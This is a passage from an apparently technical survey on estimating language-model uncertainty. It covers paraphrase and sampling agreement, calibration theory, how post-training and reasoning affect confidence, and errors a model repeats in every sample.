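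Rewording was not the only cause of the improvement. The researchers chose the settings for each test using 30 questions with known answers. In the tuning runs they list for GPT-4, the best settings always raised the temperature from 0.7 to either 1.0 or 2.0. A higher temperature alone reduces calibration error when a model is overconfident, because it lowers the agreement rate. However, paraphrasing gave the lowest error in more than half of the comparisons with the other two ways of changing the prompt.

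### Why answer frequencies might recover a probability

*Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) describes conditions under which the share of matching answers equals a probability that the model computes. This helps explain why that share should work as a confidence score, which SPUQ's results do not.

The network turns the prompt into a vector $\mathbf z$, its final representation, before it outputs a token. If A and B are the only possible answers, A's logit minus B's is $m=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf z+b$, where $\mathbf w$ and $b$ are fixed parameters of the network. Softmax gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and greedy decoding returns A whenever $m$ is positive.

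Each rewording shifts the representation slightly. Let $m$ now be the logit difference at the average representation over all rewordings, and let $Z$ be the amount that a random rewording adds to it. The theory assumes that $Z$ follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, for which the chance that $Z$ is at most $t$ is $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The greedy answer to a random rewording is A if $m+Z>0$, so

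$$P(\text{A})=P(Z>-m)=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The probability that a rewording returns A equals the softmax probability of A at the average representation. If that probability is 0.8, about eight in ten rewordings will return A, even though greedy decoding is not random. A user who sees only text can therefore estimate this probability, which the company keeps hidden.

The frequency of A across rewordings is the probability the model gives A, not the chance that A is true. The proof doesn't use the correct answer at any step. If A is wrong and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the model will still answer A for 80% of the rewordings. The frequency is therefore well calibrated only if the model's own probabilities are.

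The frequency of A also depends on how strongly the rewordings shift the representation. If $Z$ is spread $s$ times as widely, the frequency becomes $1/(1+e^{-m/s})$, which is the formula for a temperature of $s$. The strength of the rewording acts as a second temperature, which the user of a black-box model cannot measure. If the rewordings tend to favour one answer, $Z$ is not centred on zero and the frequency is also biased. Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of $Z$ for one model, one question set and one style of rewording, and found it roughly logistic.

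The experiments used Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. The model wrote ten rewordings of each question, in one of four styles. The most verbose style, expansion, adds context to the question. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two related question sets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
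| One greedy answer, always 100% confident | 0.742 | 0.50 | 0.517 |
| Repeated sampling of the original wording | 0.746 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Greedy answers to expanded wordings | 0.602 | 0.847 | 0.509 |

The method that scored an AUROC of 0.50 gives every answer the same confidence, so it could not have scored anything else. Repeated sampling is a fairer baseline for rewording's 0.85, and rewording still ranked the answers much better than repeated sampling did.

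But accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, because the method replaces the original answer with the most common one across the rewordings. The rewordings therefore caused some of the errors that the score detected. The Brier score, which reflects both effects, hardly changed. (Yang and colleagues add up the squared distances over all the answer options, so a wrong answer given with full confidence scores 2 instead of 1.) On ARC-Easy, all four rewording styles gave Mistral a worse Brier score than always trusting the greedy answer. For the less accurate Llama models, rewording improved on that baseline in 22 of 24 comparisons, although repeatedly sampling the original wording did about as well or better on ARC-Challenge.

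One printed example suggests why accuracy fell. The original question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva. Mistral's expanded version asks which organ or region begins these changes "through enzyme secretion". Two of the wrong options begin with the word "Enzymes", so the added phrase points towards them. Mistral wrote the rewordings without being given the options, so it could not check for this overlap. SPUQ avoids the loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to estimate its uncertainty.

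### Different questions that need the same fact

Paraphrases of a question all have the same answer. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024) went beyond paraphrasing and used different questions that depend on the same fact. For the bridge in the earlier examples, one such question is "How old was the bridge when it closed in 1990?", which nobody can answer without knowing the year it opened.

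The DiverseAgentEntropy method runs five copies of one model, called agents. Each agent gets a different question as background and also answers the original one. The agents then interact in pairs. In each round, an agent sees the question and latest answer of an agent that disagrees with it, then keeps or changes its own answer. The process stops when all the agents agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds, or after a maximum number of rounds.

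The final score is the entropy of the agents' answers, with less weight for agents that changed their answers more often. If agent $j$ changed its answer in $r_j$ of $R$ rounds, its weight is proportional to $R-r_j+1$. Suppose that after four rounds, three agents have always answered 1932, and two have each ended on 1934 after three changes. The weights are 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, so 1932 gets a share of 0.79 and the entropy is 0.51. With equal weights, the share would be 0.60 and the entropy 0.67.

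Across five question sets combined, the method had an AUROC of 0.833 on Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy from five samples of the original question. On Llama 3 70B, the figures were 0.713 and 0.694. Both models date from 2024.

Feng and colleagues argue that many errors occur because a model has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it in some contexts. As evidence, they report that on questions where all the agents ended on the correct answer, an average of 19% of the first-round answers, given before any discussion, had been wrong. This fits their explanation, but the selection leaves out every question on which discussion led the agents to a wrong answer. Agents may also agree because one persuades another, without the second having retrieved the fact. In a check of 50 questions that the model could not answer, the agents agreed on "I don't know" for 54%, agreed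 on a wrong answer for 10% and never reached agreement for 36%.

The researchers also prove that with enough agents and rounds, the answers converge to the model's "true" distribution if the model knows the answer. But the proof assumes that all but a limited number of rounds bring the agents closer to that distribution on average, which is already most of the conclusion.

Varied questions produce a lot of disagreement on their own. When Claude 3 Sonnet answered five of them without discussion, it declined 34% of questions, compared with 13% for a vote among five ordinary samples. Accuracy on the remaining questions was only a little higher, at 85.8% compared with 82.3% for the vote. With discussion and a strict threshold, the model declined 22% and got 88.3% of the rest right. Discussion therefore accounts for a good part of the method's success, so the results are weaker evidence about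 rewording itself.

### Inv-Entropy

The score in *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of questions that could have led to a given answer. This reverses the usual calculation, which measures how varied the answers to a question are.

The method starts with $n$ wordings and their answers, and converts all of them to embeddings. It then builds two tables of probabilities. The entry $P_x[i,j]$ is the similarity of wordings $i$ and $j$ divided by the sum of row $i$, so that each row adds up to 1. $P_y$ does the same for the answers. To work back from answer $j$ to a wording, the method steps from $j$ to a similar answer and from there to a wording similar to the one that produced it:

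$$P(x_i\mid y_j)=\sum_k P_y[j,k]\,P_x[k,i], \qquad H=-\sum_{i} P(x_i\mid y_i)\log P(x_i\mid y_i)$$

The sum for $H$ includes only the pairs that match a wording with its own answer, so $H$ is not an ordinary entropy. The model answers each wording several times to allow for sampling noise. The program then picks one answer per wording at random and computes $H$, repeats these two steps, and averages the results.

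Suppose four wordings each have a similarity of 0.8 to the others, and answers count as either identical or unrelated. $H$ is then 1.39 if all four answers are the same, 1.41 if they split two and two, and 1.44 if all four differ. $H$ rises with disagreement, but the values are so close together that they are useful only for ranking. If the four wordings had identical embeddings, $H$ would be 1.39 whatever the answers were.

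The method therefore needs wordings that differ noticeably. Song and colleagues wrote a program that replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes some keywords, and recombines pieces of the results. Its rewordings gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on all three question sets where they compared the two. But a broader or narrower term usually changes what a question asks, and the program checks only for similarity, which is a weaker test than the paraphrase filters described earlier.

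Song and colleagues tested Inv-Entropy on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using paraphrases written by ChatGPT. It had the highest AUROC on all five question sets, from 0.695 on grade-school maths to 0.788 on trivia. Semantic entropy scored between 0.518 and 0.679. Inv-Entropy's lead over the best existing method was large on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions (0.780 against 0.648), but on the other four sets it was between 0.014 and 0.054, with error margins of about 0.05 on each score. Another weakness of the comparison is that kernel language entropy scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on every set, far worse than chance. Reversing that score would make it useful, which suggests that the researchers computed or applied it incorrectly.

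### Does variation between wordings mean ignorance?

Researchers often call the two parts of the split epistemic (due to a lack of knowledge) and aleatoric (due to the matter itself). Gao and colleagues, Cox and colleagues, and Song and colleagues call variation between wordings epistemic and variation among samples aleatoric. The reasoning is that paraphrases have the same correct answer, so a model that had properly learned it would give it for every wording, and any difference between wordings is a fault that better training could remove.

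Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, used nearly the opposite names. They compared the explanations that models give for their answers across paraphrases and across repeated samples. They called the variation across paraphrases "sample" uncertainty, because it comes from changing the input, and the variation across repeated samples "model" uncertainty, because it comes from the model's own randomness. They did not use the words aleatoric and epistemic, but Gao and colleagues gloss those words as "data-wise" and "model-wise", so the two papers' labels conflict.

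In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the same formula but swap the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Their inputs are clarifications that each give an ambiguous question one meaning, so disagreement between the answers to different clarifications measures the question's ambiguity and counts as aleatoric. They treat the entropy that remains within each clarified question as epistemic, but admit that this departs from the traditional definition. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) avoid both terms. They call variation across paraphrases "input ambiguity" and take a high value as a reason to ask the user what the question means.

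| Source | Between inputs | Within one input |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Cox, Song and their colleagues | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Tanneru and colleagues | "Sample" uncertainty | "Model" uncertainty |
| Hou and colleagues (clarified questions) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Taparia and colleagues | Input ambiguity | Decoding randomness |

Part of this dispute is only apparent. The formula splits entropy by whatever differs between the distributions, and that difference determines what the second term means. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the term counts as epistemic when the average is over several models and as aleatoric when it is over interpretations of the question. Hou and colleagues deliberately change the question's meaning, while Gao and colleagues try to preserve it, so both can be right about their own inputs.

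"Ambiguity" is a poor name for what this score measures when the rewordings are true paraphrases. One of Taparia and colleagues' examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on a particular date in 1993. Its five paraphrases scored 0.72 for input ambiguity, although the question is clear and the person asking could add nothing useful.

Their results on trivia also suggest that variation across paraphrases is related to missing knowledge. This variation predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 on Llama 3 8B and 0.76 on Gemma 3 27B. Their separate measure of "knowledge gaps", based on disagreement among five slightly retrained copies of the model, scored 0.50 on both, no better than chance. The copies may have been too similar, since each had only one short round of training on a small number of added parameters.

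But "epistemic" does not fit well either, because wording can also affect answers to questions that have no correct answer for the model to learn. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put five open survey questions, such as the respondent's occupation or city, to four post-trained models 200 times each. Using a random paraphrase for each request raised the entropy of the answers by about 1 nat on average, while changing spacing and punctuation raised it by only 0.02. The increase was largest where the original wording had produced the least varied answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the entropy of answers to the question about the most important problem rose from 1.26 to 2.92.

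Conversely, a model can lack knowledge of the answer and still give the same distribution of answers to every wording. This case matters more for detecting errors. In the second row of the first table, the model answers "yes" and "no" equally often for every wording. If the question has a definite answer, this uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, but the split places all of it within wordings, which Gao and colleagues label aleatoric.

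Yang and colleagues' theory makes the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty even less clear. If the theory holds, the greedy answers to many rewordings estimate the model's probability at the average representation, as would repeated sampling from that representation. The same uncertainty would then count as epistemic under one method and aleatoric under the other.

Errors are even harder to detect when the model has learned something false. Song and colleagues give a mathematical argument for rewording that also shows where it fails. They treat the truth as a function $f^*$ that stays constant across paraphrases, and the model as an approximation $\hat f$. They prove that, for small changes in wording, the variance of $\hat f$ depends on the angle between the gradients of the two functions. If the model's output is always too high by the same amount, so that $\hat f=f^*+c$,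 the gradients are the same and the variance is zero, however large $c$ is. Rewording can therefore detect only errors that change with the wording.

Taparia and colleagues sorted trivia questions into low, medium and high groups by how much the answers varied across paraphrases and across repeated samples. When both kinds of variation were low, 17% of the answers were still wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looks for these consistent errors by comparing different models, since two models can each be consistent and still give different wrong answers.

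## Why agreement can indicate correctness, and how training affects it

Neither repeating a question nor rewording it involves an answer key, so agreement can indicate correctness only if the model's answers are related to the truth in the right way. This takes three assumptions:

1. The samples reflect what the model has learned, rather than the sampling settings or a habit such as favouring the first option in a list.
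2. The model's distribution over meanings is calibrated, so the probability of its leading answer matches how often such answers are right.
3. Right answers coincide, while wrong answers scatter.

A low temperature can make samples agree more than the model's probabilities justify, and so can response biases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options rather than their content.

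If the distribution is calibrated, a user can read the agreement rate as the probability that the answer is correct, give or take sampling error. If the model's answers are merely more scattered when it is wrong, agreement is useful only for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose a model's most common answer has a 60% share of the samples whenever it is right and a 30% share whenever it is wrong. Agreement then separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, although the shares are badly calibrated.

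*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tests several versions of the scatter assumption. The most useful version is that a right answer resembles the other samples more than a wrong answer does. It is useful because a user can measure this resemblance without knowing which answers are right. Tests on eight datasets, covering question answering, summaries and database queries, broadly supported the assumption. But a difference that holds on average across a dataset may not hold for every question. If seven of ten samples give the same wrong answer, that answer will resemble the other samples more than a right answer does.

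Independent samples can agree on a wrong answer if the model is more likely to give that answer than other wrong ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated which wrong answers a model tended to give to each question, then simulated independent votes with those tendencies. For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement seen when the most common answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition maths. The data for the open models and for GPT-4.1 came from different procedures, so the gap may not be due to the models.

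### How likely a unanimous answer is to be right

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on scatter. Let $a$ be the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right, $u_r$ the share of those right answers that are unanimous, and $u_w$ the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{unanimous})=\frac{a\,u_r}{a\,u_r+(1-a)\,u_w}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its samples all agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. That gives 48 unanimous answers that are correct and 4 that are wrong, so a unanimous answer is correct about 92% of the time.

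| Accuracy | Right answers that are unanimous | Wrong answers that are unanimous | Chance that a unanimous answer is right | AUROC of unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 10% | 92% | 0.85 |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 46% | 0.70 |

How well agreement indicates correctness depends mostly on how often wrong answers are unanimous. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong answers are unanimous, a unanimous answer has a 75% chance of being correct. Making every right answer unanimous would raise that chance only to 79%, while reducing the unanimous share of wrong answers to 10% would raise it to 92%.

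The AUROC in the table is calculated by scoring unanimous answers as 1 and all others as 0. It does not depend on accuracy, so it stays at 0.70 when accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, even though most unanimous answers are wrong at 30%. Users therefore cannot judge from a published AUROC how far to trust a unanimous answer on harder questions.

Results from real models can come close to the less favourable rows. In the test by Arana and colleagues described earlier, 91% of correct majority answers were unanimous, but so were 40% of wrong ones. Unanimous answers were still correct 90.5% of the time, largely because 81% of all majority answers were correct.

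In Ding's results on harder questions, high agreement was only a weak sign that GPT-4.1 was correct. The data include 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. These figures imply high agreement on 83% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones, so high agreement raised the chance of being right only from 48% to 52%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, it raised the chance from 52% to 64%.

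The samples came from 53 people on a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions and recorded the versions. The two models were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more with each other.

A model's sampled answers can also disagree when its answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, points out that a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, got 38.6% of GPQA questions right. If it knew 18% of the answers and guessed the rest, 53% of its right answers were lucky. Even a perfect measure of what it knew would then predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.735, compared with the 0.605 achieved by agreement between sampled answers.

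### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

Developers train a base model to predict text, without rewarding it for knowing how often it is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why its answers can still be calibrated. They group sampled answers by meaning, use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and check whether that group's answer is right.

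Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its leading meaning a probability of 0.7, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Shifting probability until the leading meaning has 0.6 would lower the average loss by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

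The adjustment multiplies the probability of every answer with the leading meaning by a factor $r$, here 0.643, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. It leaves the relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type, with $r$ depending on the model's confidence, would lower its loss.

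The theory then assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier mathematical work supports a weaker version of this assumption. It requires only that training has not missed a simple correction, so the model need not be the best possible.

Whether the correction is simple depends on how the model writes. It produces one token at a time, so it has to adjust the probability of each token according to where that token is likely to lead. Let $g$ be the probability that an answer continuing from a given token ends up with the leading meaning. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by

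$$1-(1-r)\,g$$

before rescaling. Suppose the question asks where a treaty was signed, and Paris is the leading answer at 0.7. An answer that begins with "Paris" is certain to mean Paris, so its factor is 0.643. An answer that begins with "London" has a factor of 1. One that begins with "It", as in "It was signed in ...", still has a 0.7 chance of ending in Paris, so its factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Paris" becomes less likely, "London" more likely, and "It" stays the same.

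To make this correction, the model must be able to estimate its own answer distribution before it writes the first token and as it continues. It does not have to be able to identify the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network can make the correction if these estimates are available, but they do not prove that training will produce it.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they can anticipate their own answers. A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but is much less likely to for a long calculation, where it can't predict the result before working through the steps. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a different objective, though it does not rule it out.

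### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They put five solved examples in each prompt and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.

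Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. This included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated if its samples disagree often enough.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Imitating examples uses the same kind of loss as predicting text, so according to the theory it should harm calibration less. The result is consistent with this, although it comes from a single family of models.

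Step-by-step reasoning also led to poor calibration on the maths problems. Base models that were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning became underconfident when they reasoned first. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

Underconfidence arises when the most common answer is nearly always right but makes up only a modest share of the samples. Suppose a solution takes six steps and the model gets each step right 92% of the time, so it reaches the right result in about 61% of attempts. If its errors lead to many different wrong numbers, each is much less common than the right answer, and a vote among 50 samples almost always picks the right one. The confidence is then about 0.61, but the accuracy of the vote is nearly 100%. If a user rejected every answer with less than 80% agreement, nearly all the rejected answers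 would be correct.

The researchers also tested the proposed cause directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of final answers the model would give. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. The add-on predicted worst for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases. This is a correlation across 15 cases, but it supports the theory more specifically than the overall results do.

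Even if every step of the theory is right, it has an important limit, because the loss compares the model's answers with text rather than with facts. If people often write something false, a model that predicts text well will repeat it about as often. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions. Calibration is also an average over a set of questions, so overconfidence on one topic can offset underconfidence on another.

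### Earlier findings

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues saw post-training disturb a model's calibration. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to increase a reward based on people's preferences. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations.

Adjusting the temperature can repair the distribution if training has sharpened all of it by about the same amount. It cannot help when training has moved the model towards a wrong answer, because it does not change the order of the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature could not fix. Users cannot make this repair if the model's temperature is fixed.

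Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested whether answer frequency indicates correctness. They introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, and asked four OpenAI models each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. The more often a model gave its most frequent answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the answer's share of the 100 responses was roughly equal to its accuracy, whereas the models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

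This result seems to conflict with the finding that post-training and reasoning harm calibration, since o1-preview had gone through both. The type of question may explain part of the difference, because reasoning changes the answer to a calculation more than it helps with recalling an obscure fact. The method also matters, because Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching text, which can understate agreement and so make an overconfident model look better calibrated. But they kept only questions that at least one earlier OpenAI model had got wrong, which probably made the GPT-4o models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

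### Why rewarding correct answers can increase agreement

Developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. If it gives A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

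$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

This is highest when $q$ is 1, so the reward favours a model that always answers A, with full agreement and 60% accuracy. Training to predict text would instead favour answering A 60% of the time, because the loss becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that turns out to be right.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with a correctness reward raised its average confidence on competition maths problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but the model also became too confident in wrong answers. Its confidence varied less between answers, with the variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

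### What happens when a model reasons

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one usually mixes the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same parameters. The study drew eight samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 from three sets of maths problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. It then measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, this chance is

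$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if four samples are wrong and three of those agree, $C$ is 0.5. The average rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, four of which are in the table.

| Model and question set | Chance that wrong answers coincide, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 8B, GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 |
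| 32B, GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The values are higher on GPQA partly because a four-option question has only three wrong answers, so even random errors would match a third of the time. Althoubi also tested whether reasoning only appears to concentrate errors because it solves the easier problems and leaves the ones with a tempting wrong answer, by comparing only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The increase in concentration remained in all nine comparisons with enough problems.

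Reasoning made wrong answers agree with each other more often, but it also made them rarer. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

The net effect on ranking was small. For the 8B model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.952 on MATH-500 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. On the other four sets combined, the figures were 0.869 and 0.805. The 32B model showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. But AUROC was higher without reasoning on only three of the five sets, and averages across eight different models were slightly higher for the reasoning models.

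Unanimous answers can be more reliable even when the AUROC is lower. Suppose a reasoning model is right 95% of the time and gives unanimous answers on 95% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. Unanimity then has an AUROC of only 0.73, but a unanimous answer is right 97% of the time. In the earlier example with 60% accuracy, the AUROC was 0.85, but a unanimous answer was right 92% of the time. The reasoning model's unanimous answers are more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes overall, although unanimity is less useful for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

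*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from 2025 models on the US law school admission test. On one test of 77 questions, GPT-5 answered 97.4% correctly and gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4%. The leading models made few errors, but they repeated each one in all five samples, so agreement could not reveal them.

The result is more favourable on a larger set of 1,037 questions, where disagreement between samples was still a useful warning even though the model, GPT-5, was very accurate. Its first answer was right 97.3% of the time, and voting raised this to 99.0%, correcting 18 wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong. The samples were unanimous on 92.8% of questions. At most about 1% of these unanimous answers were therefore wrong, whereas the first answer was wrong on at least 24% of the roughly 75 questions where the samples disagreed.

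Reasoning can improve calibration when a model starts out overconfident. In Ding's data, prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step on GPQA raised the accuracy of its most common answer from 52% to 58%, while average agreement hardly changed, and expected calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.22. This is consistent with the results for base models, which were well calibrated before they reasoned, so their calibration had more room to get worse. The effect on how well agreement ranks answers by correctness was less certain. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and barely changed on competition maths.

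### Training wrong answers to disagree

A correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether the model repeats it or not. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, added a second reward for agreement that tracks correctness. During training, the model answers each question eight times. Let $Q$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat p$ be the share of the other seven answers that mean the same. The total reward is

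$$Q+\lambda\,\bigl[Q\hat p+(1-Q)(1-\hat p)\bigr]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. Suppose four answers are right, three share one wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With $\lambda=1$, each right answer earns 1.43, each shared wrong answer 0.71, and the lone wrong answer 1. The model learns to repeat right answers and to vary wrong ones.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be chosen carefully. If one answer is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer gets $\lambda$, so a weight above 1 would reward the wrong answers more. Yu and colleagues started at 0.8, when right answers were rarer, and increased the weight to 1.2 during training. Using the second reward alone reduced Llama's accuracy on the training task to about 3%, because the model could get that reward by giving varied wrong answers.

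The researchers trained three post-trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of short factual questions. They computed confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 samples. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Model | Measure | Before this training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
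| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ECE | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | ECE | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

With both rewards, average accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of what training on correctness alone achieved. The loss was larger for Llama on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 27.0% with both rewards and 30.8% with only the correctness reward. The correctness reward alone changed calibration very little in these tests, so they only weakly support the claim that it causes overconfidence.

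The AUROC figures may also overstate how well the method works. Yu and colleagues counted a question as correct only if at least half of its samples were right, so a question whose right answer appeared in 40% of samples counted as a failure. This rule always counts a question with widely scattered samples as wrong. The calibration results avoid this problem because they use the average accuracy of the samples. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the experiments covered only questions with short answers.

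*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also changes the training objective. It uses a smooth substitute for AUROC so that training improves how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, as well as accuracy. On two Qwen2.5 maths models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method gave better calibration than training on correctness alone, and equal or higher accuracy.

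Another option is to train the model to report its uncertainty without trying to change its answers. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each training question and measured how much their meanings varied, using the von Neumann entropy described earlier. They converted this entropy into a probability of error by fitting a curve to questions with known answers. They then rewarded Qwen2.5 7B for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. The trained model needs to give only one answer and one estimate, so the user avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling.

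On trivia and search questions, this reduced expected calibration error from 42.0% to 7.2%. A reward based directly on whether each answer was right reduced it to 15.7% but ranked answers slightly better (AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815). On GSM8K, which was not used in training, the two methods had calibration errors of 3.2% and 33.3%, respectively, and ranked answers about equally well.

Because the training targets are calculated from agreement between samples, the uncertainty that the model learns to report can be wrong in the same ways as agreement. The fitted curve changes the scale of the agreement scores but keeps their order, so a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample has the same low uncertainty target as a right answer that it gives in every sample.

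## Wrong answers that a model gives every time

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that the model makes in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues stated that semantic entropy would miss such errors, but they did not measure how common they are. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did so in *Too Consistent to Detect*, and called them self-consistent errors. They started from the greedy answer $r^{g}$ and drew $k$ samples $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The greedy answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

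$$r_1\equiv r_2\equiv\dots\equiv r_k\equiv r^{g}$$

where $\equiv$ means "has the same meaning as". If even one sample differs, the error is inconsistent, or scattered. The researchers drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and compared meanings by two-way entailment. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.

The sampling settings affect which errors count as self-consistent. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and at a temperature of 1 it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. Fifteen samples would then all be wrong 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 samples would be wrong 83% of the time. A self-consistent error is therefore one that the model nearly always makes at particular settings, and for some of these errors, the model would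 give a mix of answers at a higher temperature.

### How their frequency changes with model size

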